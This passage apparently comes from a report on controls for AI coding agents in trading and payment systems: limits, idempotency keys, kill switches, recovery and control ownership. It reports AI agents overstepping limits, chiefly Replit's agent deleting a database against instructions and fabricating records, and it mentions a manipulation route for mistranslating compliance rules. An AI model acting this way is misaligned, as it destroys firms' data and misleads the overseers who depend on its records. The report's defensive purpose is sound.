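Compliance staff write a rule in English in advance, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle translates it into Lean, corrects whatever the checker rejects, and stores the result. Each time the agent wants to trade, a program intercepts the order, adds facts such as the capital available, and combines them into a mathematical statement that the order obeys the stored rules. The order goes to market if Lean can verify the statement; otherwise, the gateway blocks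 it and logs the reason.

Rashie reports no experiments with orders. The paper's speed figure, 5 microseconds per check, comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Speed is probably not the obstacle, because Example A's router sends an order every two milliseconds, and comparing two numbers takes far less time than that in any language.

The choice of rule matters much more. Ten per cent of $40 million is $4 million, so the gateway would correctly prove that each $5,000 order complies, 500 times a second. If "available capital" shrinks with each order, the gateway eventually stops the router, but only when less than $50,000 of the $40 million is left. The proof guarantees that the order satisfies the rule as written in Lean, but the rule has the usual weakness of a per-order limit.

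The paper acknowledges that translation is another risk. Someone who can manipulate Aristotle's input might get it to map a forbidden action to a permitted term, and the checker would then verify the wrong rule. Rashie proposes a fixed table of terms and a first phase in which the gateway only records its decisions, so that staff can compare them with human reviews. This comparison would produce an error rate, which the proposal currently lacks.

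#### The claim about exclusive control

Rashie also argues that a filter based on a language model fails the market access rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" because, even if it blocks 99.9 per cent of forbidden trades, it could still miss one.

This seems to confuse who controls a check with how certain the check is. SEC staff explain exclusive control as the broker's ability to monitor its controls directly, and its exclusive ability to adjust them. A language-model filter that only the broker's staff can change could meet that requirement. A Lean gateway whose rules an outside supplier could edit would fail it, however sound the proofs. Nor does the rule demand certainty, since its standard is that controls be "reasonably designed". (The paper also has the SEC introducing the rule in response to Knight's failure, which came almost two years after its adoption.)

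A better argument for Rashie's conclusion is that a broker would struggle to justify a language model as a reasonable way to enforce a capital threshold when simple addition enforces it exactly. The 99.9 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the filter's misses were random, it would cut Example A's $2.5 million a second to $2,500. But the router's orders are almost identical, so a filter that passes one will probably pass the rest. Such a filter might still help as an extra check ahead of the fixed limits, for instance by flagging orders that look odd for a particular customer.

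Proving that the check itself is correct may be more useful than proving that each order passes it. Amazon used Lean to prove general properties of Cedar's core, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it. A broker could similarly prove once that its exposure check never lets the total past the limit, under any sequence of orders, fills and cancellations, and then run the check as an ordinary fast program. Proving each order separately adds little when the rule is a single comparison. It might add more where dozens of rules interact, and a trial there would be a fairer test of order-by-order proof.

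## Limits on payments before they become final

A payments firm that sends money by mistake can recover it only if the payment system allows a reversal or the recipient agrees to return it. Unlike a broker, the firm can't offset the error with another trade, so it can lose the full amount. How tight its limits need to be therefore depends on the payment system it uses.

### What the sender can undo

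The table compares the main US systems.

| System | When the payment becomes final | What the sender can do about a mistake | Limit on one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Often months later, when the time for disputes runs out | Dispute it through the bank that issued the card | Set by the card's issuer |
| Batch transfer (ACH) | After settlement, apart from returns and reversals | Reverse a duplicate or wrong amount within five banking days, if the money is still there | $1 million for same-day payments |
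| Wire (Fedwire) | When the Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank | Ask for the money back | Just under $10 billion |
| Instant payment (FedNow, RTP) | Within seconds | Ask for the money back | $10 million |
| Blockchain transfer | Seconds to about an hour later, once the network confirms it | Ask the recipient, if anyone knows who that is | The balance in the wallet |

Card disputes protect whoever paid by card. They might help a customer whose AI agent bought the wrong thing, but not the firm in Example B, which sends money out.

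In an ACH reversal, the firm's bank sends a second payment that debits the recipient's account for the same amount. The reversal fails if the recipient has already withdrawn the money. Nacha's *Increasing the Same Day ACH Dollar Limit Request for Comment* (2025) proposed the same higher limit for debits and credits, partly so that firms could still reverse a mistaken credit on the same day. If the limit rose to $10 million only for credits, a firm that sent $5 million by mistake in the morning could not take it back that afternoon in one payment.

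The limits on fast payments have risen quickly. FedNow raised its limit from $500,000 to $1 million, and then to $10 million in November 2025. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) attributes the second increase to commercial demand. RTP, a rival network owned by large banks, had raised its limit to $10 million in February 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *FedNow Announces a $10 Million Transaction Limit, Set for November*. Same-day ACH started with a limit of $25,000 and will reach $10 million on 17 September 2027, according to Nacha's *Same Day ACH Per Payment Limit to Increase to $10 Million* (2026).

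None of these limits would help much in Example B, because the firm's whole daily run of $3 million is below FedNow's limit for a single payment. Even if the payout software read cents as dollars and sent each seller $15,000, every payment would be far below that limit.

A bank may set a FedNow limit lower than the network's to suit its own risks, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) notes. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes a feature that also lets banks set thresholds on the value and frequency of payments for different groups of customers. A payments firm could ask its bank for a tight threshold. Since the threshold is outside the firm's systems, a coding agent working there can't change it.

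### Controls the firm can build

#### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a fixed label on a payment instruction that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. The firm creates the key when it decides to pay, using facts that will not change, such as "seller 4417, payout for 3 March", and saves it before sending anything. When the first instruction arrives, the receiving system stores the key with the result. If the reply gets lost, the firm can retry with the same key as often as it likes, because the receiving system will find the key in its records and return the first result instead of paying again.

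The mistake to look for in an agent's change is generating the idempotency key inside the retry routine. Each attempt then has a different key, so the receiving system treats each retry as a new payment. The code looks right to a reviewer because every instruction carries a key. A key that includes the time of sending has the same fault.

Some payment providers delete keys after about a day, so a firm that retries Friday's failed payouts on Monday may find that the provider no longer recognises the keys. A key can also be too broad. One made from only the seller and the date would block a legitimate second payout on the same day. The receiving system should reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount, because one of the two amounts must be wrong.

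When a bank doesn't accept keys, the firm can put a small program between its payout software and the bank to keep the list of keys. This program would have its own login and releases, like the broker's separate program for order limits. The same problem arises if the bank doesn't answer, so the program must check the bank's records before resending anything.

#### Caps, payees and funding

Per-payment, per-batch and hourly caps catch different faults. With an average payout of $150, a cap of $2,000 per payment would stop all the $15,000 payouts in the cents example but none of the duplicates in Example B. A batch cap catches a file that contains too many payments. An hourly cap catches a program that sends ordinary batches too often, and gives staff time to notice before payments reach the daily cap.

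A list of approved payees restricts the payout software to accounts that another system has verified. Before the first payment to a new or changed account, someone should confirm the account with the seller, using contact details already on file. These checks guard against fraud and against a code change that mixes up two columns of account numbers. They don't catch duplicate payments, because the sellers in Example B are all legitimate payees.

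The firm can also send payouts from a prefunded account, which holds only the money needed for the day and has no overdraft. When the account is empty, the bank refuses further payments whatever the firm's software does. Automatic top-ups would remove this limit, so neither the payout software nor a coding agent should be able to move money into the account.

#### People, delays and records

Under two-person release, one person prepares a payment and another sends it. Nobody can check 20,000 payouts individually, so the second person has to approve the whole batch. But a repeated run in Example B would look the same as a normal one, with 20,000 payouts worth $3 million. The approval screen therefore needs to show how much the firm has already sent that day and how much it owes. Each approval should also cover one file and work only once. Otherwise, the retry code could send an approved file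 again without a new approval.

A delay gives people time to cancel. The firm might hold any transfer above $50,000 for four hours, but it has to do so before it sends the order to its bank. In Example B, delaying the retries would be more useful. If the firm waits until the bank's end-of-day record shows which payouts failed, a few sellers may get their $150 a day late. Avoiding $60,000 in duplicates justifies that delay, although sellers who rely on daily payouts might object.

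Reconciliation means comparing separate records of the same money: what the ledger shows the firm owes, which instructions the firm sent and what the bank paid. Many firms do this at the end of the day or month, but a firm that sends instant payments should also do it during the run. If it sends payouts in groups of 500 and compares the records after each group, it can find a fault after at most $75,000 of payments. As in the tests, the comparison needs the bank's own record.

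### Example B with different controls

The firm expects to pay out $3 million, so a daily cap at 120 per cent of the forecast is $3.6 million. The table shows how each control, used alone, would affect the two faults in Example B.

| Control | 2% of replies arrive late | Connection drops after the run, and the code repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 duplicates, $60,000 | 20,000 duplicates, $3 million per repeat |
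| $3.6 million daily cap that counts instructions sent | 400 duplicates, $60,000 | 4,000 duplicates, $0.6 million |
| $3.6 million daily cap that counts confirmed payouts | 400 duplicates, $60,000 | 20,000 duplicates, $3 million per repeat |
| Prefunded account holding $3.1 million | 400 duplicates, $60,000 | 666 duplicates, $99,900 |
| Correct idempotency key | None | None |
| New key generated at each attempt | 400 duplicates, $60,000 | 20,000 duplicates, $3 million per repeat |

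The first run uses $3 million of the cap and leaves $0.6 million, enough for 4,000 duplicates at $150 each. The loss stays at $0.6 million however many times the code retries that day.

A cap on payouts can block a repeated run only if it counts every instruction as soon as the firm sends it. If the connection drops and the confirmations are lost, a cap that counts confirmed payouts will still be at zero after the first run, and the whole repeat will fit under it. An engineer could easily make this mistake, because counting confirmed payouts seems more accurate.

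The cap doesn't stop duplicates caused by late replies, because the extra $60,000 brings the day's total to only $3.06 million. A cap of 101 per cent would stop some of them, but it would also interrupt payments on any day that was slightly busier than expected. It might also block the wrong payments, because any retries sent during the run would use up the allowance and leave sellers at the end of the list unpaid.

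The forecast should come from the ledger of what the firm owes. If the firm based it on the previous day's payments, repeated payments that reached the cap unnoticed would raise the next day's forecast to $3.6 million and its cap to $4.32 million.

The cap is useful even though a correct key stops every duplicate, because the agent in Example B is rewriting the retry logic, where a change is most likely to break the key. If the key breaks, the cap still limits the loss to $0.6 million. The firm should check that it could afford to lose that much, and keep less money in the account if it couldn't.

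### Three payments that went wrong

In August 2020 Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, and paid off a loan that wasn't due until 2023. A federal court in New York found that three people had approved the transaction. They believed that ticking one box would send the principal to an internal account, but they needed to tick two more. They saw a final warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount.

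Some lenders returned Citibank's payment, but others kept about $500 million. A court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court did not overturn that ruling until September 2022. The third approver added little protection because all three approvers misunderstood the software in the same way. A cap of about $9.4 million, 120 per cent of the interest due, would have blocked the payment even if nobody understood the screen.

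Santander's UK bank made a mistake closer to Example B. On Christmas Day 2021, it made about 75,000 payments twice on behalf of some 2,000 business customers. The duplicates came to £130 million, an average of about £1,700 each, and the bank paid them with its own money. It blamed a scheduling problem. Each duplicate would have looked normal because it was an exact copy of a genuine payment. Idempotency keys are meant to prevent such duplicates, but they would have worked here only if the bank had created them before the point where the schedule ran twice.

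The third error involved an AI agent that controlled its own money. According to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, someone on social media asked for a small donation from Lobstar Wilde, a bot created by OpenAI employee Nik Pash. The bot sent them its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. The tokens were worth $441,000, and nobody could reverse the transfer. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and gives little detail, so it is weak evidence that the bot misinterpreted the request. The market value may also overstate the loss, since selling that many tokens at once would probably have lowered their price.

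Whatever the cause, the bot could spend everything it had in one transfer. Its owner could have left $500 in the wallet the bot controlled and kept the rest in a second wallet that only a person could open. A list of approved payees wouldn't suit a bot meant to give small sums to strangers. Lending protocols such as Moonwell can also lose money irreversibly through a wrong price, and in that case the limit has to be in the protocol's own code.

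### Outside agents in customers' bank accounts

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab announced within one week in October 2026 that customers could not use outside AI agents to move their money. Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, dozens of times a week. The firms still allow authorised services to read balances.

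Their reasons differ slightly. Albu (2026) writes in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citigroup wants to protect customers' accounts and information, while JPMorgan worries about thousands of "rogue agents" and is building its own protective tools. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent developers to decide who should be liable when an agent authorises a payment.

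#### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Banks have begun to put responsibility for AI agents' actions on customers. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the bank has emailed customers asking them not to give their passwords to AI assistants. Customers who do could be held responsible for what the agent does, subject to consumer protection law. In November, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported a similar message from Wells Fargo. Regulators are reportedly looking more closely at such policies (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

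PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's argument at a conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Proving what the instructions were is difficult. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, and a customer who asked for shoes "around $100" may disagree with the developer about whether $140 was allowed. The lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

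Liability also affects who builds the limits. A customer who bears the loss has a strong reason to want a cap on the agent's spending but may have no way to impose one. The bank can easily cap spending from the accounts it holds, but it has less reason to offer a cap if it bears none of the loss.

#### The commercial motive

Banks have a financial reason to keep outside agents away. The average US checking account pays 0.1 per cent interest, and an agent could move idle cash to an account paying between 3.3 and 5 per cent. According to Albu, lenders themselves have raised this prospect with regulators. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 per cent on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That is an extreme case, since many depositors would never use an agent or would leave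 their money where it is.

The banks' own products make critics' suspicions more plausible. PYMNTS reported in October that JPMorgan is building a tool called Smart Cash that moves customers' cash automatically, and that Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A bank that considers its own software safe to move money needs to explain why outside software is different. It can answer that it is able to test its own tool and set the tool's limits, but can't do either for an agent that logs in with a customer's password.

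The current ban serves both safety and profit, so it doesn't show which matters more to the banks, but their next step may. If safety is the main concern, banks could soon let outside agents transfer money between accounts in the same customer's name, with a daily cap, because those transfers are fairly easy to undo and payments to strangers may not be. If they instead let agents make capped purchases but still block transfers to higher-interest accounts, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

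### Whether payments need a market access rule

The market access rule binds the broker, the last firm that can refuse an order. In payments, the equivalent firm is the bank that submits the payment to the network. A similar rule might require that bank to set a hard cap on the value each business customer can send per hour and per day, check for duplicates, and let only its own staff raise the cap. Someone senior at the bank could certify the controls every year, as with the broker's limits.

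Nacha's rules already require a bank to set an exposure limit for each firm whose ACH payments it submits, and to monitor and enforce that limit. FedNow's thresholds are optional for banks. That seems backwards, because a firm can reverse some mistaken ACH payments but can only ask for a FedNow payment to be returned.

In one respect, the case for a rule is weaker here than it was for trading. Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks and affected investors who had nothing to do with the firm. A duplicate payout mostly hurts the firm that sent it, which already has good reason to prevent it. But payments firms often hold money that belongs to others. If the firm in Example B sent three repeated runs and couldn't recover the $9 million, its sellers might not get their next payout.

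A bank also can't tell whether a firm that has sent $3 million twice owed the money twice. A bank's cap at 120 per cent would still let through the $0.6 million in duplicates, which only the firm's own keys or ledger could prevent. A badly set cap could also cause harm, for example by blocking a payroll the day before a holiday. Any rule would need a quick way for staff at the bank and the firm to approve a genuine increase together.

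Regulators have not moved in this direction so far. The banking agencies left agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes them for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite course. A payment cap could avoid this dispute, because it works the same way whether a person, an agent or an old program caused the error.

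The case for shared rules may be stronger when agents from different companies deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that some failures arise between agents from different organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. Suppose a buyer's agent treats a missing receipt as a failed payment and pays again, while the seller's agent treats the second payment as a new order and ships more goods. Each firm's software follows its own rules, and each firm's records look consistent. If a shared rule made both firms use one key for the purchase and its payment, either could recognise the repeat.

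A narrow rule seems justified for payments that become final within seconds. It would require banks to set a hard cap on each business customer's total payments and to accept idempotency keys. Banks already have the tools to apply the cap, so the extra cost should be modest. The main uncertainty is how often faults like the one in Example B occur, because a firm that recovers a few hundred duplicate payments has no reason to make them public.

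## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

A limit caps the damage from a faulty program but leaves the program running. In Example A, the router would keep sending 500 orders a second even though a hard block rejected them, and it would start buying again as soon as someone raised the limit. The limit might also be missing or broken, as at Knight. A firm therefore needs ways to notice a fault, stop the program and correct whatever it did.

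### What to watch

The most reliable warnings come from comparing the firm's records with someone else's. The Futures Industry Association's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends drop copies, which are an exchange's own reports of a firm's trades, sent almost as soon as the trades happen. If a drop copy shows trades that the router hasn't recorded, the router may be faulty.

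The table suggests signals for the two example firms, with illustrative figures.

| Signal | Comparison | Alert | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders out against orders in | Shares traded and open, using the exchange's reports, against the customer's order | None, because the stop comes first | Any excess |
| Position against limit | Gross exposure against the $10 million limit | $8 million | $10 million |
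| Refused orders | Refusals by the firm's own checks against a normal day | 5 in a minute | 20 in a second |
| Profit and loss | Trading losses against a set amount | $100,000 in an hour | $400,000 in a day |
| Price data | Time since the feed's last update | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Ledger breaks | The bank's record of payments against what the firm owes | A payment still unmatched after ten minutes | A payment that exceeds what the firm owes the seller |

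A router that is working properly rarely hits a limit, so 20 rejected orders in a second suggest that a program is repeating itself. The firm should then stop the program instead of rejecting its orders all day. Checks on price data address a gap the SEC found at Knight, which could not test whether its systems were using stale data.

Profit and loss often gives a late warning. A router that keeps buying can push prices up, so its position may show a paper profit until the firm tries to sell.

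A lack of alerts can mean that a check has stopped working, as happened at Citigroup in 2021. To detect this, a firm can send an oversized order each morning in one of the test securities that exchanges provide, and raise an alert if its own check lets the order through.

Every alert needs a named reader and a deadline. Knight's 97 emails and Citigroup's 284 alerts went to groups, and nobody in those groups acted in time. The person on duty might have 30 seconds to acknowledge an alert before it passes to a deputy, who has another 30. If neither responds, the monitoring program stops the algorithm. Alerts must also be few enough to read. If each takes five minutes to investigate, one person can handle 12 an hour. When a single basket breaks a limit 284 times, the program should send one message with the total value.

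Exchanges also send warnings. NYSE emails firms at 50, 75 and 90 per cent of their credit limits, and Nasdaq's 2020 guide to its kill switch lists five warning levels between 50 and 95 per cent. These warnings, like those on the firm's own limits, help only when exposure builds slowly.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes a kill switch for trading agents that run on an AI model, linked to confidence signals from inside the model rather than its reported confidence. This wouldn't help with Example A, because a router written by a coding agent doesn't have to contain any AI. A model can also be confident and wrong, so a firm should still rely mainly on positions and payments.

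### Kill switches by level and effect

FIA encourages trading firms to build their own kill switches, able to stop a single trading system where possible. It suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to use them. A firm can place switches at four levels:

| Level | What it stops | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | A single router or payout program | The source of the fault is clear | Other faulty programs keep running |
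| One account | Everything that trades or pays from that account | Nobody can tell which program is at fault | Healthy programs stop too |
| The firm | All orders and payments | Several programs are faulty, or the firm can't trust its own records | The whole business stops |
| The exchange | Everything the firm sends to that exchange | The firm's own switch has failed | Restarting may depend on someone else |

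Exchanges may divide their switches further. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes three levels on its futures exchanges: a single connection, a trading firm, and everything one clearing firm guarantees. Each block is independent, so lifting the block on a trading firm doesn't lift a separate block on one of its connections. A trading firm can't lift a block that its clearing firm set.

A stop can block new orders, cancel waiting ones or cut the connection. Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, offers a "panic cancel" that deletes waiting orders, a halt status that blocks new orders but leaves the waiting ones, and a stop button that does both (Deutsche Börse, 2023). The panic cancel would be useless in Example A, because the router keeps sending orders that fill at once.

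Cutting the connection to the exchange is the crudest way to stop trading. Some exchanges then cancel the firm's waiting orders automatically, but FIA wants this service to remain optional because cancelling orders can add risk. If the firm hasn't turned the service on, its orders stay in the market and can still trade. Either way, the firm stops receiving trade reports over that connection. It is safer to block new orders first, then cancel the waiting ones and confirm with the exchange that none remain. The firm should cut the connection only if the block fails.

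Exchanges' kill switches also have gaps. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, blocking new orders takes less than a second, but cancelling existing ones can take longer. The switch doesn't cancel mass quotes, the sets of prices that market makers send in one message. It also leaves waiting orders in place while a market is closed and during the last 30 seconds before it opens. Nasdaq's switch acts only after trades have breached a limit, counts each of Nasdaq's three share markets separately and misses orders passed to other exchanges. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* explains that a block on its futures exchange lapses when the system restarts for the next trading segment, so a faulty router blocked in one session could start trading again in the next.

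The firm's main switch should therefore be in its own gateway, where one action stops trading on every exchange. If staff had to use four exchanges' switches in turn, at 20 seconds each, Example A's router would keep trading on the last exchange for 80 seconds.

### How long a stop takes

The exposure that builds up before a stop is:

*order value per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to decide + seconds to act)*

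The table applies this to Example A, where the router buys $2.5 million of shares a second. It assumes that no exposure limit is working and that selling the shares costs 6.9 per cent, as at Knight.

| Stop | Detect | Decide | Act | Exposure | Loss | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 2 seconds | 1 s | 0 s | 1 s | $5 million | $0.35 million | 0.9% |
| Rehearsed person, 1 minute | 5 s | 40 s | 15 s | $150 million | $10 million | 26% |
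| Unrehearsed person, 5 minutes | 5 s | 235 s | 60 s | $750 million | $52 million | 129% |

With the five-minute stop, the broker loses more than its entire $40 million of capital. At Citigroup's loss ratio of 3.4 per cent, it would lose about $26 million and might survive. The loss would equal the broker's capital at a ratio of 5.3 per cent.

Five minutes is realistic. Citigroup's trader took three and a half minutes to cancel the basket after looking at the desk's position, and Knight's router ran for 45 minutes.

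The same formula can show how much time a firm has:

*longest time to stop = acceptable loss ÷ (order value per second × loss ratio)*

If the broker will accept a loss of $1 million, it has 5.8 seconds to stop trading at full speed, which is too short for a person to react. During the pilot, when the router sends only one $5,000 order a second, the broker has about 48 minutes, even if the pilot's position limit fails. The broker can therefore rely mainly on a person to stop trading during a pilot, but full-speed trading needs an automatic stop.

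Suppose the firm in Example B sends ten payouts a second, worth $1,500 in total. If the code is repeating a run, stopping it after two seconds lets through $3,000 of duplicates, and stopping it after five minutes lets through $450,000. These sums are much smaller than the broker's exposure, but the firm could lose all of the money, while the broker lost 6.9 per cent of its exposure.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that monitoring and stops cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Its proof assumes no review can intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fits a single instant payment, which nobody can stop after the bank has sent it. But a payout run consists of separate payments, so stopping a run of 20,000 duplicates after the first 500 prevents the other 19,500.

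### Automatic and human stops

Automatic stops sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose Example A's two-second stop has one false alarm a month, and each costs $20,000 in lost business. That adds up to $240,000 a year. Each time a real fault occurs, the automatic stop saves about $51 million compared with the five-minute human stop. If no exposure limit is working, the automatic stop is worth having even for a fault that happens once in 200 years.

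If the $10 million limit works, the automatic stop saves much less, reducing the loss from $690,000 to $345,000. It then pays for itself only if faults occur more often than about once every 17 months. The case for an automatic stop depends mostly on how likely the limits are to fail. FIA writes that a kill switch may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate limits, but a firm may be wrong about whether its own limits are adequate, as Knight was.

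#### Trades and payments left half done

A stop can create a loss by interrupting a hedge. Suppose a trading desk has sold $8 million of borrowed shares and is about to buy index futures to offset the risk. If the stop blocks the futures order and the market rises by 2 per cent, the desk loses about $160,000. FIA notes that a kill switch may let through orders that reduce risk, but CME Group's lets a blocked firm send only the messages that keep its connection alive. The desk therefore needs another way to hedge, such as an account at a second broker where it can place orders manually.

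If someone shuts down the payout program after it sends an instruction but before it records the bank's reply, its records won't show whether the seller has received the money. The stop should therefore block new instructions but let the program keep receiving and recording replies. Any payout whose outcome is still uncertain should keep its original idempotency key.

#### Reluctance to stop

People may hesitate to use a kill switch because the cost of stopping is obvious, while they can only guess at the loss it prevents. In Example A, each minute they spend discussing it costs about $10 million. Written guidance on when to disconnect, which Knight's staff lacked, makes the decision easier.

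FIA calls the kill switch a last resort. That makes sense when an exchange is deciding whether to shut out a whole firm, but less so when a firm is deciding whether to stop one router that it changed that morning. The firm should list the people who may stop a program without asking anyone, and promise not to punish them for false alarms. They should stop it if:

- nobody can explain a position or a group of payments within 30 seconds
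- an exchange, bank or customer reports strange orders or payments
- two different alerts about the program arrive within five minutes
- any alert on the day of a release has no clear explanation

Slowing the program down is a useful compromise between alerting a person and stopping it. Hedgeweek's *Eurex Clearing introduces pre trade risk limit functionality* describes three responses to successive limits: an alert, an automatic slowdown and an automatic stop. If Example A's gateway cut the router from 500 orders a second to five, and a person took another five minutes to stop it, the router would send another $7.5 million of orders in that time, at a cost of about $0.5 million. The slowdown must not apply to cancellations, which FIA says a rate limit should never reject.

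### Restarting

A program that has stopped because of a suspected fault should stay off until people decide to restart it. They might require the following:

- Someone has found the cause, or has switched off the function that failed.
- The firm's positions or payments match the exchange's or bank's records.
- The limits are no higher than before the stop.
- Two people approve, including one from risk management, and neither of them wrote the fix.
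- The program restarts at pilot size.

After a false alarm, the two approvers can use a faster procedure. If outside records confirm that the program's orders or payments were correct, it can return to full speed within minutes. Without this procedure, staff may loosen the triggers to avoid the inconvenience.

Restarting on an exchange can involve several steps. After a firm breaches its credit limit, NYSE requires it to bring its total back under the limit, by cancelling orders or raising the limit, and then to approve the restart. Nasdaq requires a telephone call. On Eurex, a stop imposed by a clearing firm stays in force until that firm releases it. The broker should write these steps down in one place before it needs them.

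It may be reasonable to let an agent trigger a narrow stop, but it should never be able to lift one. Exchanges' tools may not separate these two permissions. A firm triggers Nasdaq's switch by setting its limit below the day's running total, so anyone who can stop trading this way can also change limits. At NYSE, the access level that permits a stop also permits a restart. The agent should therefore go through the firm's own switch, which can accept a stop from the agent and refuse a restart.

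### The recovery sequence

Once the program has stopped, the firm should freeze all releases, including configuration changes. It should enforce the freeze by suspending the credentials that can deploy software, because an agent may not follow an instruction. Replit's agent deleted a database despite being told to change nothing. The firm should also save the logs and a copy of the faulty program before anyone changes them.

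The next task is to find out what the firm owns and owes, using records from the exchange, the clearing firm or the bank. The firm's own records may be wrong, as Knight's risk monitor was. Agents can also create false records. The Stack reports that Replit's agent deleted real user records and generated fake ones. The unwanted position is the difference between what the firm traded and what its customers and traders ordered.

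Short positions need attention first because the firm must deliver the shares it has sold. Knight's router marked short sales as ordinary sales, and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. The SEC found that these failures broke two further rules.

The firm can then unwind the position or try to recall the payments. Selling quickly costs more when the position is large compared with normal trading volume, while selling slowly leaves the firm exposed to price changes. In Example A, a $5 million position spread over many shares might take minutes to sell, but $750 million would probably take much longer. A person should place these trades through a separate tool, because the faulty router can't be trusted with them.

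For payments, the firm should first cancel any instructions that the bank hasn't yet accepted, then request ACH reversals and ask for the return of instant payments. In Example B, the firm may be able to deduct the duplicate $150 from a seller's next payout if its contract allows, which would be much easier than pursuing thousands of people.

The firm should contact exchanges, clearing firms and banks as soon as it stops the program, without waiting for a full explanation. Exchanges may be able to cancel some trades, and a bank may still be holding payments. Customers need to know which orders or payouts are affected and when they will hear more. Regulators may need a report too, so the incident plan should list the contacts and deadlines for each.

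The final step is a review that looks beyond the immediate cause. If late replies led to duplicate payouts, the firm should check every program that retries an instruction, including those that send refunds and tax payments. FINRA suggests keeping a record of significant system problems, which would help reviewers notice when small incidents share a cause. Reviewers also need an accurate list of controls. Knight's list was so incomplete that staff spent considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls.

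### Why an agent should not repair a live system alone

During an incident, an agent can search a day's logs, compare versions of the code and draft a fix faster than an engineer. It can do all this with a read-only copy of the data and a test environment. But to change the live system, it would need powerful credentials just when the firm is least sure what is happening.

Letting the agent that wrote a fault repair it is especially risky. In Example B, an agent that still treats a missing reply as a failed payment could try to repair a stalled payout run by sending it again. It could also overwrite the records people need to find the cause.

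Once the program has stopped, there is much less reason to hurry. Suppose the broker earns $50,000 from its router in a trading day of six and a half hours. Keeping the router off for an hour to review the agent's fix costs about $7,700 in revenue. A faulty router losing money at Knight's rate would lose that much in less than a twentieth of a second.

The Stack argues that firms need a tool that can undo an agent's specific actions. Such a tool would need a complete log of what the agent did, and it would help with deleted files and altered settings. But it could not undo a trade or an instant payment, so a person should still approve each change to a live money system, even one that only restores an old setting.

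### Rehearsing

Practice shortens the time people take to decide and act. In a test environment, someone can plant a fault in the router without telling the people on duty, then time how long they take to notice it, decide to stop and complete the stop. The firm should use its slowest result when it estimates exposure. If five drills take 40, 45, 50, 60 and 240 seconds, the average of 87 seconds allows $218 million of purchases in Example A, while the slowest drill allows $600 million.

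Some drills should take place when the usual staff are away, as they were during Citigroup's error. European and UK rules require firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

The firm should also practise with its exchanges and banks. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* recommends making a test call while the firm has orders in the market but no emergency. Cancelling an order by telephone may require the firm's identifier, the account number, the order number and the quantity, which staff may struggle to find under pressure.

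A weekend drill on CME can show that a block works, but it can't test cancellation, because the exchange's switch doesn't cancel orders while the market is closed. The broker can test cancellation on a quiet day by placing a few small orders through one connection at prices unlikely to trade, using the switch on that connection only, and checking the exchange's records. Afterwards, someone must remove all test data, which Knight failed to do in October 2011, and confirm that every switch and limit is back at its normal setting.

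## Who should own each control

Two people should approve a restart after an incident, and the firm has to name them beforehand. It also has to name who is responsible for every test, limit and switch. The FCA found trading firms that had never documented who was responsible for their controls on orders. The Goldman employee who lifted the blocks in 2013 wrongly believed he had the authority to do so.

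### A proposed division of work

In the table, the developer is the engineer who gives the agent its task and submits the result. Platform engineering runs the release pipeline, the servers and the logins. Independent risk is a team whose pay doesn't depend on trading or payment revenue, and internal audit reports to the board. No regulator prescribes this entire division of responsibilities, and a firm could reasonably change parts of it.

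| Control | Who sets it | Who may change it | Who can stop the system | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's access | Head of platform engineering | The same person, with risk's agreement for live-money systems | Engineer on duty, by suspending the agent's login | Internal audit, by trying forbidden actions |
| Required and hidden tests | A test engineer who did not direct the agent | The test engineer, with risk's agreement to remove a test | Test engineer, by holding the release | Risk, by planting faults |
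| Release of a change | Head of platform engineering, who also names approvers from outside the developer's team | The same person, but not during a release | Developer, approver, or trading or payments head | Compliance, by comparing releases with approval files |
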